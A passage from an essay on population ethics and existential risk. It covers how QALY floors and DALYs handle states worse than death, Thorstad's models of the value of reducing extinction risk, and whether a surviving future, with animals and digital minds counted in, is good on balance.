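| Hungary | 5 | −0.848 |

The German minimum more than tripled in size between the two questionnaires, and the American one grew fivefold. The change in method probably explains much of the difference, since Germans and Americans are unlikely to have come to fear illness that much more. This is a reason not to read much into any single minimum.

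The share of states below zero varies just as widely. It was over a third in the 1990s UK set, 5.1% in the 2018 English set, 4.1% in the older American set and 19.8% in the newer one. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Alava and Wailoo, 2026) reports a mean of 0.322 and a variance of 0.084 for the new UK set. As a rough estimate, about 13% of its weights would be negative if they followed a bell curve. The same approximation gives 33% for the 1990s set, which is close to the true figure.

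Far fewer people are actually in such states. Cheng and colleagues found that 1.2% of English adults scored below zero on the new UK set. Their survey covered only private households, so it missed people in care homes, some of whom are probably among the worst off.

Several studies found that the average negative answer barely changes as states become more severe, which raises some doubt about whether people can distinguish between states below zero at all. *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation* (Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier, 2022) suggests that this average may be misleading, because people start giving negative answers at different levels of severity. Suppose Ann gives a state −0.5 and Ben gives it +0.1. For a more severe state, they answer −0.7 and −0.1. Both think the second state is worse, but the average of the negative answers has risen from −0.5 to −0.4, because it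 now includes Ben's mild answer.

### DALYs have no states worse than death

The World Health Organization and many researchers in global health use a different unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which measures health lost instead of health enjoyed. The burden of a disease is the years of life lost to it, plus the product of the years people live with it and a disability weight. Disability weights run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead.

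For states between full health and death, a disability weight is roughly 1 minus a quality weight. The worst health state in the UK's valuations would have a disability weight of 1.567, but the scale stops at 1. Ten years of the worst agony can therefore add at most ten DALYs, the same as losing those ten years to an early death. On this scale, ending a life early never reduces the measured burden, however bad that life is.

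DALYs are even less suited to comparing whole futures, because they measure only losses. An empty planet has a burden of zero, and so does a planet where everyone lives a full lifespan in perfect health. Someone who tried to minimise DALYs over all future generations would have no reason to prefer the populated planet.

### What a floor near −1 implies for vast suffering

QALYs can represent a future worse than extinction, but the lowest score a health state can get limits how much the suffering in that future can count. If the worst state scores −1, one year of full health cancels one year in that state. If it scores −0.567, as in the UK, one year of full health cancels about 1.8 years.

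Imagine a future with 1,000 billion years of life in full health and 100 billion years in the worst state. Its total depends on the weight we give that state:

| Weight of the worst state | Total, in billions of QALYs |
|---|---|
| −0.567 (the 2026 UK value set) | +943 |
| −1 (the lowest answer in current interviews) | +900 |
| −10 | 0 |
| −39 (the lowest answer in the older interviews, before rescaling) | −2,900 |

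The method of rescaling interview answers can therefore determine whether such a future scores as better or worse than extinction. The method hardly matters for most patients, but it matters a great deal for a suffering risk, because nearly all of the disvalue comes from states near the bottom of the scale.

There are good reasons to think the usual floor understates extreme pain. The −1 comes from the number of healthy years on offer, not from what people said about pain. The questionnaire is also coarse. Someone with agonising arthritis and someone being burned alive would both have to answer "extreme", so 55555 covers a wide range of suffering, and a single weight can't be right for all of it. Sampson and colleagues likewise distinguish the worst state people can imagine from the worst state a questionnaire defines. Most members of the public have also never experienced anything like the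 worst states they are asked to judge.

Religious belief and attitudes to euthanasia also affect the answers, so people may refuse to choose death for reasons unrelated to how bad a state feels. If half the public gives a state −1 and the other half gives it +0.2 because they would never choose to die, the average is −0.4, and someone in that state who rates it −1 gets a weight far above their own judgement. Averaging also assumes that one person's −1 is as bad as another's. *Towards a Pluralistic Conception of Value in Health* (Schneider, 2023) questions this kind of averaging, negative weights, and the practice of setting death at zero.

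The first argument for a floor is that the alternative, −39, is an accident of method too. It was the lowest possible answer only because interviewers worked in steps of three months. Steps of one month would have allowed −119. Few respondents probably had such ratios in mind, and some may have refused to spend any time in the state, however short. In the van Nooten study that Sampson and colleagues cite, more than 40% of participants didn't realise that a ten-year time trade-off implied a shorter life than they could otherwise expect. Stretching the scale to fit such answers would give the most extreme or confused respondents far more influence than everyone else.

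This seems a fair defence of the floor for health services, which need a stable average and rarely deal with patients who score below zero. It doesn't show that a year of the worst agony is only about as bad as a year of health is good. Some philosophers think such a year is much worse than that, and the interviews can't show that they are wrong because the method doesn't allow scores below the floor.

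### Lives that QALYs were not made for

NICE uses QALYs to compare treatments for patients who already exist. Sampson and colleagues argue that only differences between QALY totals matter for this purpose, so researchers could leave death out of the interviews and anchor the scale to something else. Raising a patient's quality weight from 0.3 to 0.5 for ten years gains two QALYs, and adding 0.2 to every weight wouldn't change that gain.

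The argument seems right for treatments that improve years the patient would have lived anyway, but not for those that add years. Ten extra years are worth three QALYs at a weight of 0.3 and five at 0.5. Biz and colleagues reanalysed 39 NICE decisions using the new UK value set, which scores most states higher than the old one, with smaller gaps between them. The QALY gain from cancer drugs, which mostly prolong life, rose by 12.5% on average. For drugs for other conditions that improved patients' quality of life but didn't extend their lives, it fell by 37.5%.

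The zero point affects the score of a new life even more, because all of its years are extra years. Eighty years at a weight of 0.1 score +8 QALYs if a life is worth starting at any weight above 0, but −8 if it has to reach 0.2. The interviews measure when existing people would rather die, not when a life is worth starting. Someone may want to continue a bad life because of children or unfinished plans, but a person who was never born would have neither. Zero on the QALY scale may therefore be lower than the neutral level required for total utilitarianism.

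The interviews also ask people about their own health. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, notes that people may answer differently when asked how a health service should share out its resources. The question of whether to bring billions of people into existence is even further from what the interviewers asked.

The scale has a maximum as well as a minimum. In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 44.6% of adults reported no health problems (profile 11111) and so scored exactly 1, however happy they were with their lives. If people in the future were far happier than anyone is today, each year of their lives could still score at most 1 unless we extended the scale upwards. To extend it, we would have to consider more than health and decide how much better bliss is than ordinary good health.

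QALYs are also hard to apply to very long lives, because multiplying a weight by a number of years assumes that people trade off time at a constant rate. On that assumption, someone who would swap ten years in a given health state for eight healthy ones would also swap 1,000 for 800. The interviews cover spans of ten or twenty years, so they don't show whether people would feel that way about a life of 1,400 years. Bostrom partly allows for this by also considering cases in which each additional QALY is worth less than the one before.

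The questionnaire is hard to apply to minds unlike ours. A chicken can't fill it in, and a digital mind may have no body to wash or move. We could write new questions for them, but we would still need weights, and health economists are cautious about transferring weights even between groups of humans. NICE treats value sets as specific to a country, and the new UK set is for adults only. According to OHE, research has shown that the earlier adult weights are inappropriate for children, and a separate UK study is under way to value children's health.

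A digital mind might also run much faster than a human one. If it experienced a thousand years of misery in one calendar year, we would have to decide whether to count one year of suffering or a thousand. Health economists have never had to make that choice for patients.

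## How much preventing extinction is worth when future lives are added up

Most estimates of how bad extinction would be avoid these measurement problems by counting lives instead of QALYs and assuming that the average future life is good. They usually start from a comparison the philosopher Derek Parfit made in 1984. *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) retells it. One war kills 99% of the world's people, and another kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second 8 billion, a difference of 1%. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries and their descendants might flourish for billions of years.

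A total utilitarian can put a figure on the difference:

Value of reducing the risk = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of future lives × average welfare

The authors below argue mostly about the number of lives.

### How many lives are at stake

Bostrom worked this sum in 2013 on assumptions he called conservative. Humanity stays on Earth, at a population of one billion, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of 100 years each. He then supposed that we could reduce the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸:

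10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

The multiplication is correct, and it makes a change in probability far too small for anyone to notice worth 100 million lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) compares such results with bed nets, which can save a life from malaria for about $5,000, according to the charity evaluator GiveWell. At that price, saving 100 million lives would cost $500 billion, so Bostrom's reduction would be the better purchase if it cost less.

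Later estimates of the number of future lives range much more widely. Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 figures draw on Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021), and the two sets match for the three smaller regions in this table.

| Where people live | Source | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Bostrom | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ |
| Earth | MacAskill | 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
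| Earth | Newberry; Greaves and MacAskill | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar System | Newberry; Greaves and MacAskill | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | Newberry; Greaves and MacAskill | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ |
| All the galaxies we could affect | Newberry | 10³⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |

Newberry's figure for Earth is lower than Bostrom's because he expects humanity to last a million years there instead of a billion. He bases this on the fossil record and the frequency of natural disasters. For the Solar System, he multiplies Earth's population by two billion, because the Sun gives off about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth. If digital minds count as people, his largest figure rises to about 10⁵⁴.

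Newberry's overall expected number of future lives is about 10³⁰, nearly all from space settlement and digital minds. He argues that even a sceptic should expect an enormous future. His imagined sceptic gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance, rules out going further, and expects almost no resources to go to digital minds. Newberry reports 10²⁸ lives for this sceptic, but the inputs he lists multiply to only about 10²³ (10⁻⁴ × 10²⁷), which is still a billion times his figure for Earth.

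Most of these numbers describe how many people a region could support for as long as people might live there, so they are forecasts only if humanity fills the region and survives. Experts put the risk of extinction this century between 1% and 20%, but Newberry doesn't think this reduces humanity's expected lifespan much, because human-made risks can at worst cut a lifespan of a million years to zero, while lasting safety could add hundreds of millions of years.

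### What a constant risk does to the sum

Thorstad asks what happens if the danger never goes away. In a model he takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is:

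V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + …

To add up the series, multiply both sides by (1 − *r*) and subtract the result from the original. Every term on the right cancels except the first, which leaves rV = v(1 − r), and so:

V = v(1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before. If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this century and V for everything after, and v + V = v/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving by *fr*, so it adds:

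fr × v/r = fv

The risk has dropped out of the answer. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century however high the risk was:

| Risk per century | Value of the future | Value after halving this century's risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4v | 4.5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 49v | 49.5v | 0.5v |
| 0.1% | 999v | 999.5v | 0.5v |

Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, while halving a 2% risk raises it by only one. But the expected future after this century's danger has passed is a tenth as large at 20% risk as at 2%, so the two effects cancel. Since *f* can't exceed 1, even removing all of this century's risk is worth only *v*, because the danger returns in the next century.

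Removing ten percentage points of risk may be harder than removing one, which is a reason to compare cuts of the same absolute size. For people who think the risk is high, this comparison weakens the case for reducing it, because each unit of probability removed is worth *v*/*r*, which is smaller when *r* is larger. With Bostrom's population of one billion (*v* = 10⁹ lives) and a risk of 20% per century (*r* = 0.2), his reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives instead of 100 million.

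The value of a single century is still large. If *v* is 10 billion lives, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of its current level is worth 100 million lives, the same as Bostrom's total. But if the risk is 20%, that means removing 0.2 percentage points, which is 200,000 times the reduction Bostrom considered. Thorstad accepts that such work may be quite valuable, but denies that it has astronomical value if the risk is as high as many of its supporters believe.

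He also tries more generous assumptions. If we could cut the risk by a fraction *f* in every future century at once, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/r. With a risk of 20%, a permanent 10% cut would add only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut would add 45 centuries. Or later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will live in them or live better. This table gives his results for a 10% cut in this century's risk alone:

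| How value grows | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

So growth can make the value of preventing extinction astronomical again, but mainly for people who think the risk is low. Steady exponential growth is an exception. If value grew by at least 25% per century forever, which requires growth of less than 0.25% per year, the sum would be infinite even at a risk of 20% per century. Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible, and that seems right for any civilisation with limited matter and energy.

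If people settled every star in a sphere expanding at constant speed, the number of settled stars would grow roughly with the cube of time. The philosopher Christian Tarsney modelled such an expansion, assuming it begins in a thousand years and moves at a tenth of the speed of light. He compared spending $1 million on reducing extinction risk with spending it on a guaranteed gain of 10,000 QALYs. Reducing the risk was better only if the continuing risk of extinction was below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill one planet before leaving for the next. If each planet takes a thousand years to fill and the next star is five light years away, the continuing risk has to be below about 0.15% per century for reducing extinction risk to be the better choice.

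### Risks that add up over time

Thorstad's *Three mistakes* makes a related complaint about Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. Bostrom's multiplication works only if the 10⁻⁸ is an extra chance of surviving the whole billion years, or ten million centuries. If every century carries the same risk *r*, the probability of surviving that long is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000. This reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6 in a million). Estimates for the present century are around 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. A reduction that looks tiny over the whole future may therefore require making every century almost perfectly safe.

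Present generations can't keep the average risk of extinction low on their own. If we run a 10% risk this century and want an average of one in a million, about a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all, and none of them could punish its successors for being careless.

This is a fair criticism of the word "small", but it depends on the assumption of constant risk. If later centuries will be safe whatever we do, removing 10⁻⁸ from this century's risk adds nearly 10⁻⁸ to the chance of surviving to the end.

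Removing one danger is also worth less when others remain. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its level. They assumed that 10¹⁶ years of life were at stake, from 10 billion people living for a million years. Under one of their risk estimates, each year of life saved cost $18–50. Thorstad recalculates this with a total risk of 20% per century from all causes, and assumes the money reduces biological risk only in this century. With 10¹² years of life per century, the future at stake shrinks to 10¹² / 0.2 = 5 × 10¹² years of life, so each year saved costs 2,000 times as much, or about $35,000–100,000.

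Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100 per year of life, so a donor who accepts his assumptions should prefer those charities. A government might still pay to reduce extinction risk, since many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

### How many people will be born

Even if humanity survives, there may be far fewer people than the Earth could support. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) projects what would happen if fertility everywhere settled at 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. Each generation would be smaller than the last, and fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born so far, so about four-fifths of all human births would already have happened. Any rate from 1.0 to 1.8 would lead to roughly 20 to 30 billion more births, because all of these rates are below the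 two or so children per woman needed to keep the population steady.

With 30 billion future lives, Bostrom's reduction is worth 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁸ = 300 lives.

Such a projection also changes the comparison between Parfit's wars, because his judgement depends on the survivors' numbers recovering. When fertility is fixed, the number of future births is proportional to the number of people alive to have children, so a war that killed 99% of people at every age would also prevent about 99% of the 30 billion births. The dead and the never born would total 37.6 billion, compared with 38 billion in a war that killed everyone, so the difference is again 1%.

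Alexandrie and Eden (2025) develop this kind of argument with standard population models in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to Alexandrie's summary, the case for prioritising extinction prevention because of its long-run effects relies on an assumption about the world's population. Thorstad infers from their work that wars and famines in the coming decades may affect the number of future lives a tenth or a hundredth as much as extinction would. Policies that increase births could also matter as much as preventing extinction, if effective ones were found.

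Geruso and Spears see their own figures as a reason to do something about depopulation now. They worry that a few centuries of decline would leave a population so small that an otherwise survivable disaster could wipe it out. They don't expect the decline itself to continue until the last couple has one child. In *Depopulation and longtermism* (2025), a summary of the published chapter, Geruso writes that no future is more likely than one in which people worldwide have too few children to replace themselves.

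Fertility might recover if groups that have many children become most of humanity, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad answers that fertility is also falling in those groups, and that children only partly inherit their parents' preference for large families. Fertility fell even though washing machines and disposable nappies made parents' lives much easier.

These are good reasons to expect a smaller population, but an expected value also includes the less likely cases. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast with a 90% chance that fertility will remain too low until 2300 to prevent population decline. If the other 10% of cases led to ten billion lives per century for a million years, they would contribute 10¹³ expected lives, more than 300 times the 30 billion. A recovery in fertility wouldn't guarantee a future that large or long, but population projections alone can't reduce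 the expected total to 30 billion unless we are almost certain that they are right.

### The time of perils

The most important reply to Thorstad is that the risk may be high now and very low later. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. Civilisations that survive it are then relatively safe.

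Thorstad gives this reply its own formula. Let the perilous period last *N* centuries at risk *r*, after which the risk drops permanently to *s*. Reaching safety is worth v(1 − s)/s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then adds:

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is never more than *v*. The second part can be enormous, because it includes the whole safe future. With a 20% risk during the perilous period, a 10% cut this century is worth:

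| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

Preventing extinction brings an astronomical gain only if the perils end soon and the later risk is extremely low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do everything possible to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

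If the perilous period is short, a high current risk also becomes a reason to work on reducing it, as most people would expect. If two perilous centuries are followed by a very safe future, cutting the current risk by 10% is worth about eight times as much when that risk is 20% as when it is 2%.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such safety, and doubts all of them. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad asks how this could reduce the risk by a factor of thousands. If all nations acted as one, for example, they would consider everyone's safety instead of only their own citizens'. But India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so unity would multiply the importance they give to extinction by less than seven. For a country with 5%, the factor would still be at most twenty.

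Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more of their income on safety. In his economic model, the best allocation of resources can eventually drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, whereas the risks people fear most come from new technology. Safety research can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries may not choose the best allocation, because each would prefer that others paid.

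Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six from all causes. Thorstad doubts that Mars would be beyond the reach of a pathogen or hostile AI capable of killing everyone on Earth.

He leaves out a fourth argument, that advanced AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the remaining risks. He says it raises too many questions for one paper. That is understandable, but the omission leaves a large gap, because AI is one of the main reasons to think that present risk is high and that the future could be very different.

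The time of perils hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if we aren't confident in it. Suppose Thorstad's objections persuade us to give only a 5% chance to the best case in the table, in which two perilous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth at least 0.05 × 160v = 8v, which is 80 times what the constant-risk model gives. For the value to be modest, we would have to think this kind of safety very improbable, not just poorly supported.

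*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty. It quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. The reply also questions how high a constant annual risk should be. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is at least ten times too high. If we find 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible, humanity's expected survival is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years. A constant annual risk of about 0.018% gives the same figure, and is much closer to 0.01% than to 0.1%. Averaging survival times favours the lower risk because it contributes most of the expected years.

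Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also defends work on extinction risk in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, and cites an estimate of 10⁵² possible future lives. With that many lives in the sum, even a very small probability of lasting safety would outweigh everything else. Whether to accept that conclusion depends on how one treats tiny probabilities.

Thorstad's model therefore seems right about what follows if the risk is high and permanent, but it doesn't show that the risk is permanent. Anyone who relies on the astronomical figures needs to assign a reasonable probability to lasting safety and explain how it could come about.

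### Reasons that do not depend on adding up future lives

Extinction would also kill everyone alive. In a world of 8 billion people, reducing its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, about 330 of them American. The US government is willing to spend about $10 million to prevent one expected death, so this reduction would be worth about $3.3 billion to the United States even if it ignored foreigners and future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on the far future. They think a democracy shouldn't rely on the argument from future lives, because it would justify reducing existential risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people now alive.

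Some philosophers think that ending humanity would be bad for reasons other than lost welfare. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reviews three such views:

- Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as a great work of art or a natural wonder might be, and that valuing it properly includes wanting it to survive.
- Samuel Scheffler thinks we have reason to extend the chain of generations under conditions in which people can flourish, and that this reason goes beyond the goodness of their lives.
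- Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard appeal to the past. Earlier people made great sacrifices for the sake of later generations, and we would wrong them by letting those sacrifices come to nothing.

Fanciullo rejects all three. He assumes that their defenders would prefer extinction to an endless future in which every life is slightly worse than no life at all, but would prefer a future of lives barely worth living to extinction. He then imagines turning one future into the other, one life at a time. If humanity has value of its own, that value should make up for some number of bad lives, and defenders would have to say how many.

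Suppose total welfare is exactly zero and one life changes from barely good to barely bad. If extinction is now better, humanity's special value was smaller than that tiny change in one life, and so negligible. If humanity's survival is still better, extinction must become preferable at some later step as welfare falls, and Fanciullo sees no non-arbitrary way to choose that step. He considers the answer that survival and extinction can't be compared precisely, just as neither Einstein nor Bach was clearly the greater genius. He replies that we would still have to say where this imprecision ends.

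The objection to a negligible value is convincing, but the objection about arbitrariness is less so. Nobody can say exactly how many paintings it would be right to lose to save a person from a broken leg, yet few people conclude that paintings have no value beyond the pleasure they give. Defenders of these views should still give some account of how much humanity's survival is worth, because without one we can't compare it with the suffering the future might contain if humanity survives.

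## Whether a surviving future is good on balance

The astronomical estimates of the value lost through extinction all multiply a number of future lives by an average welfare above zero. If the average is below zero, the same multiplication makes survival astronomically bad. We have to include bad futures in the calculation to find out whether the average is above or below zero.

### The break-even exchange rate

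Suppose humanity survives. With probability *p* the future is good and contains an amount of happiness G. With probability *q* it is bad and contains an amount of suffering B. The remaining futures contain little of either. Let *k* be the exchange rate, the number of units of happiness needed to outweigh one unit of suffering. With extinction at 0, the expected value of survival is:

pG − kqB

This is positive only if:

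k < pG / (qB)

With a 50% chance of a good future, a 1% chance of a bad one and G equal to B, the limit is 0.5/0.01 = 50. Anyone who thinks 50 units of happiness are too few to make up for one unit of suffering should, on these numbers, prefer extinction. The limit moves a lot when the inputs do:

| Chance of a good future | Chance of a bad future | Suffering in the bad future, relative to happiness in the good one | Survival is good if *k* is below |
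|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | Equal | 500 |
| 50% | 1% | Equal | 50 |
| 10% | 1% | Equal | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | Equal | 5 |
| 50% | 1% | Ten times as much | 5 |

Good futures may contain some suffering and bad ones some happiness, so in general we should compare *k* with expected happiness divided by expected suffering. Imagine two equally likely futures, one with 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the other with 1 of happiness and 10 of suffering. Expected happiness is 50.5 and expected suffering is 5.5, so we should compare *k* with about 9. It is easy to average the two futures' ratios by mistake, which would give about 50.

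In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2016 paper, Althaus and Gloor report that some notable effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money) privately put the ratio at 1,000,000 to 1. They consider this far too high because such a lopsided forecast would need an enormous amount of evidence, and because allowing for unknown unknowns and errors in one's own model should move the estimate closer to even. They also suspect wishful thinking, since most people want themselves and their families to survive.

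With *p* at 50% and G equal to B, a ratio of a million requires the chance of a bad future to be one in two million. The good futures would also have to be almost free of misery, because if one life in a thousand were as bad as the others were good, the ratio couldn't exceed 999.

Unknown unknowns seem a sufficient reason to reject a ratio of a million, but they don't bring the ratio close to one. People try to make things go well much more often than badly, and not knowing the details doesn't change that. Althaus and Gloor think the ratio is above one, plausibly by quite a bit, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They are less confident about the median future, because a few unlikely futures account for most of the expected happiness. For example, if units of happiness and suffering count equally, a 1% chance of 10,000 units of happiness and a 99% chance of one unit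 of suffering have an expected value of about +99, even though the future will almost certainly be bad.

### Animals in the total

Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, estimate the ratio by adding up the welfare of the beings now on Earth and extrapolating to the future, then explain why they don't trust the result.

Some think the average human life is probably good. Most people say they are content, and suicide accounts for only 1.7% of deaths in the United States. This is moderate evidence at best, because people with bad lives may carry on out of duty to their families or fear of hell. The suffering of the worst off might also be intense enough to outweigh everyone else's contentment.

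There are three or four farmed land animals and about 13 farmed fish for every human. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average life on a factory farm is probably bad, but they expect farming to shrink or become kinder. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest that the suffering of farmed animals may already cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing, so that the world may be no better overall than it was centuries ago.

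Wild animals far outnumber humans. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use estimates of about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per human. Most small species produce many offspring, nearly all of which die young and often painfully. If wild animals' lives count for much and are bad on average, they dominate total welfare.

How much they count depends on how we weight them. Suppose a future contains 100,000 insects for every human, and a human has a million times as many neurons as an insect. Score each human life at +1 and each insect life at −1 times its weight (all these numbers are invented):

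- Weighted by neurons, the insects count as 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 of a human, and the total per human is +0.9.
- Weighted by the square root of neurons, each insect counts for a thousandth of a human. Together they count as 100 humans, and the total is −99.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's own model changes sign in the same way. It gives settling space a positive value if they weight beings by neuron count, and a negative value if they weight them by its square root. Nobody has a good argument for choosing one of these weights over the other, so the tally is weak evidence about the sign.

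It also matters whether humanity stays on Earth. So far, we have mainly reduced the number of wild animals by destroying their habitats. If their lives are bad, this counts in favour of our survival. But a one-in-a-million chance that we would spread wildlife to a million planets adds, in expectation, as much wild animal suffering as there is on one Earth. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that we have about 200 years of industrial history to extrapolate from and perhaps 500 million years ahead on Earth alone.

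### Digital minds and the wishes of their makers

Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future agents will want, where "agents" means whoever or whatever has the power to shape the future, including AI. They compare those agents' wishes for the world with the ones we would have after long and well-informed reflection. The agents' wishes are "parallel" to ours if they value what we would value, "anti-parallel" if they seek exactly what we would want to avoid, and "orthogonal" if they care about things that leave us indifferent, such as paperclips.

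One argument for optimism is that wishes exactly opposite to ours are probably rare, because there are vastly more ways to differ from us than to be our exact opposite. Future technology would then produce much more of what we value than of what we abhor. This could be true even if most futures aren't good, as long as the good ones contain more value than the bad ones contain disvalue. That is plausible if hardly anyone in the bad futures is trying to make things bad.

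Suffering can also be a side effect, as in the earlier cases of digital workers and simulated animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call such minds "tools" and think they could greatly outnumber their makers. Nobody knows how they would feel by default. Evolution may have made pain more intense than pleasure, because a single injury can reduce an animal's number of offspring by more than any single meal can increase it. Designers wouldn't have to copy this imbalance, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that even a little concern for the tools would greatly improve their welfare.

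They also think that agents who care about welfare might build minds specifically to be happy, and that these could produce far more welfare per unit of resources than tools built to work. (The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and little of that goes to the best moments of a life.) To see how this could affect the ratio, suppose a civilisation spends 1% of its resources on happy minds and 99% on mildly miserable tools. Let a unit of resources produce 1,000 units of happiness in the first use and one unit of suffering in the second:

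- Happiness: 0.01 × 1,000 = 10
- Suffering of tools: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99

Some agents might create minds to make them suffer, out of cruelty or to carry out threats. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will devote 40 times as many resources to aims we would endorse as to the opposite aims. If deliberate suffering is as efficient to produce as deliberate happiness, this adds 10/40 = 0.25 to the suffering, for a total of 1.24. The ratio of happiness to suffering is then about 8, and anyone whose exchange rate is below that would judge survival good on balance.

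The 1,000 is the easiest of these figures to doubt. Many people think a good life also needs freedom, friendship and real achievement, and would place little value on a blissful mind without them. But pain can be terrible on its own. On this view, a unit of resources might produce only 50 units of value, while the same resources used to cause suffering deliberately would produce as much of it as before. The good then comes to 0.5 and the bad to 1.24, so survival is bad on balance even at an exchange rate of one.

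Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has negative expected value only on views that focus relatively strongly on suffering. That seems too narrow, because someone who gives good and bad equal weight could still expect settling space to be bad on balance if they think good is much harder to create.

Someone who counts only suffering might still want humanity to survive, if there is misery elsewhere that we could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give a 20% chance that we would find the universe already full of things we care about, and suppose that a quarter of altruistic resources would then go to reducing what is bad. Using their ratio of 40 to 1, about 5% of resources would relieve suffering (20% × 25% × 97.5%) and 2.5% would create it. They call these numbers wild guesses. More resources would relieve suffering than create it only if the ratio is above about 21 to 1. At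 10 to 1, 4.5% would relieve suffering and 10% would create it. Altruists who thought helping meant filling more planets with life could easily push the ratio that low.

### Leaving the decision to our descendants

If we can't tell whether the future will be good, perhaps we should survive for now and let wiser people decide later. Bostrom made this argument in 2013, and MacAskill made a version of it in 2014. Extinction is irreversible, whereas survivors who came to expect a bleak future could still decline to settle space, or even let humanity die out.

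An option is valuable only if somebody is able and willing to use it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an excerpt from Rozendal's *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long-Term Future* (2019), argues that the option to end a bad future later therefore adds little to the case for preventing extinction. Descendants who were wise, altruistic and coordinated enough to end a bad future would probably have made a good one. In the futures we fear most, the people or machines in charge would be unwilling to end them.

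Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with made-up values for settling space. We don't know whether reflection would lead us to a view that focuses on preventing what is bad or to one that also values creating what is good. We also don't know whether indifferent or good agents will be in charge. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
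| Preventing the bad matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating the good matters too | −5 | +100 |
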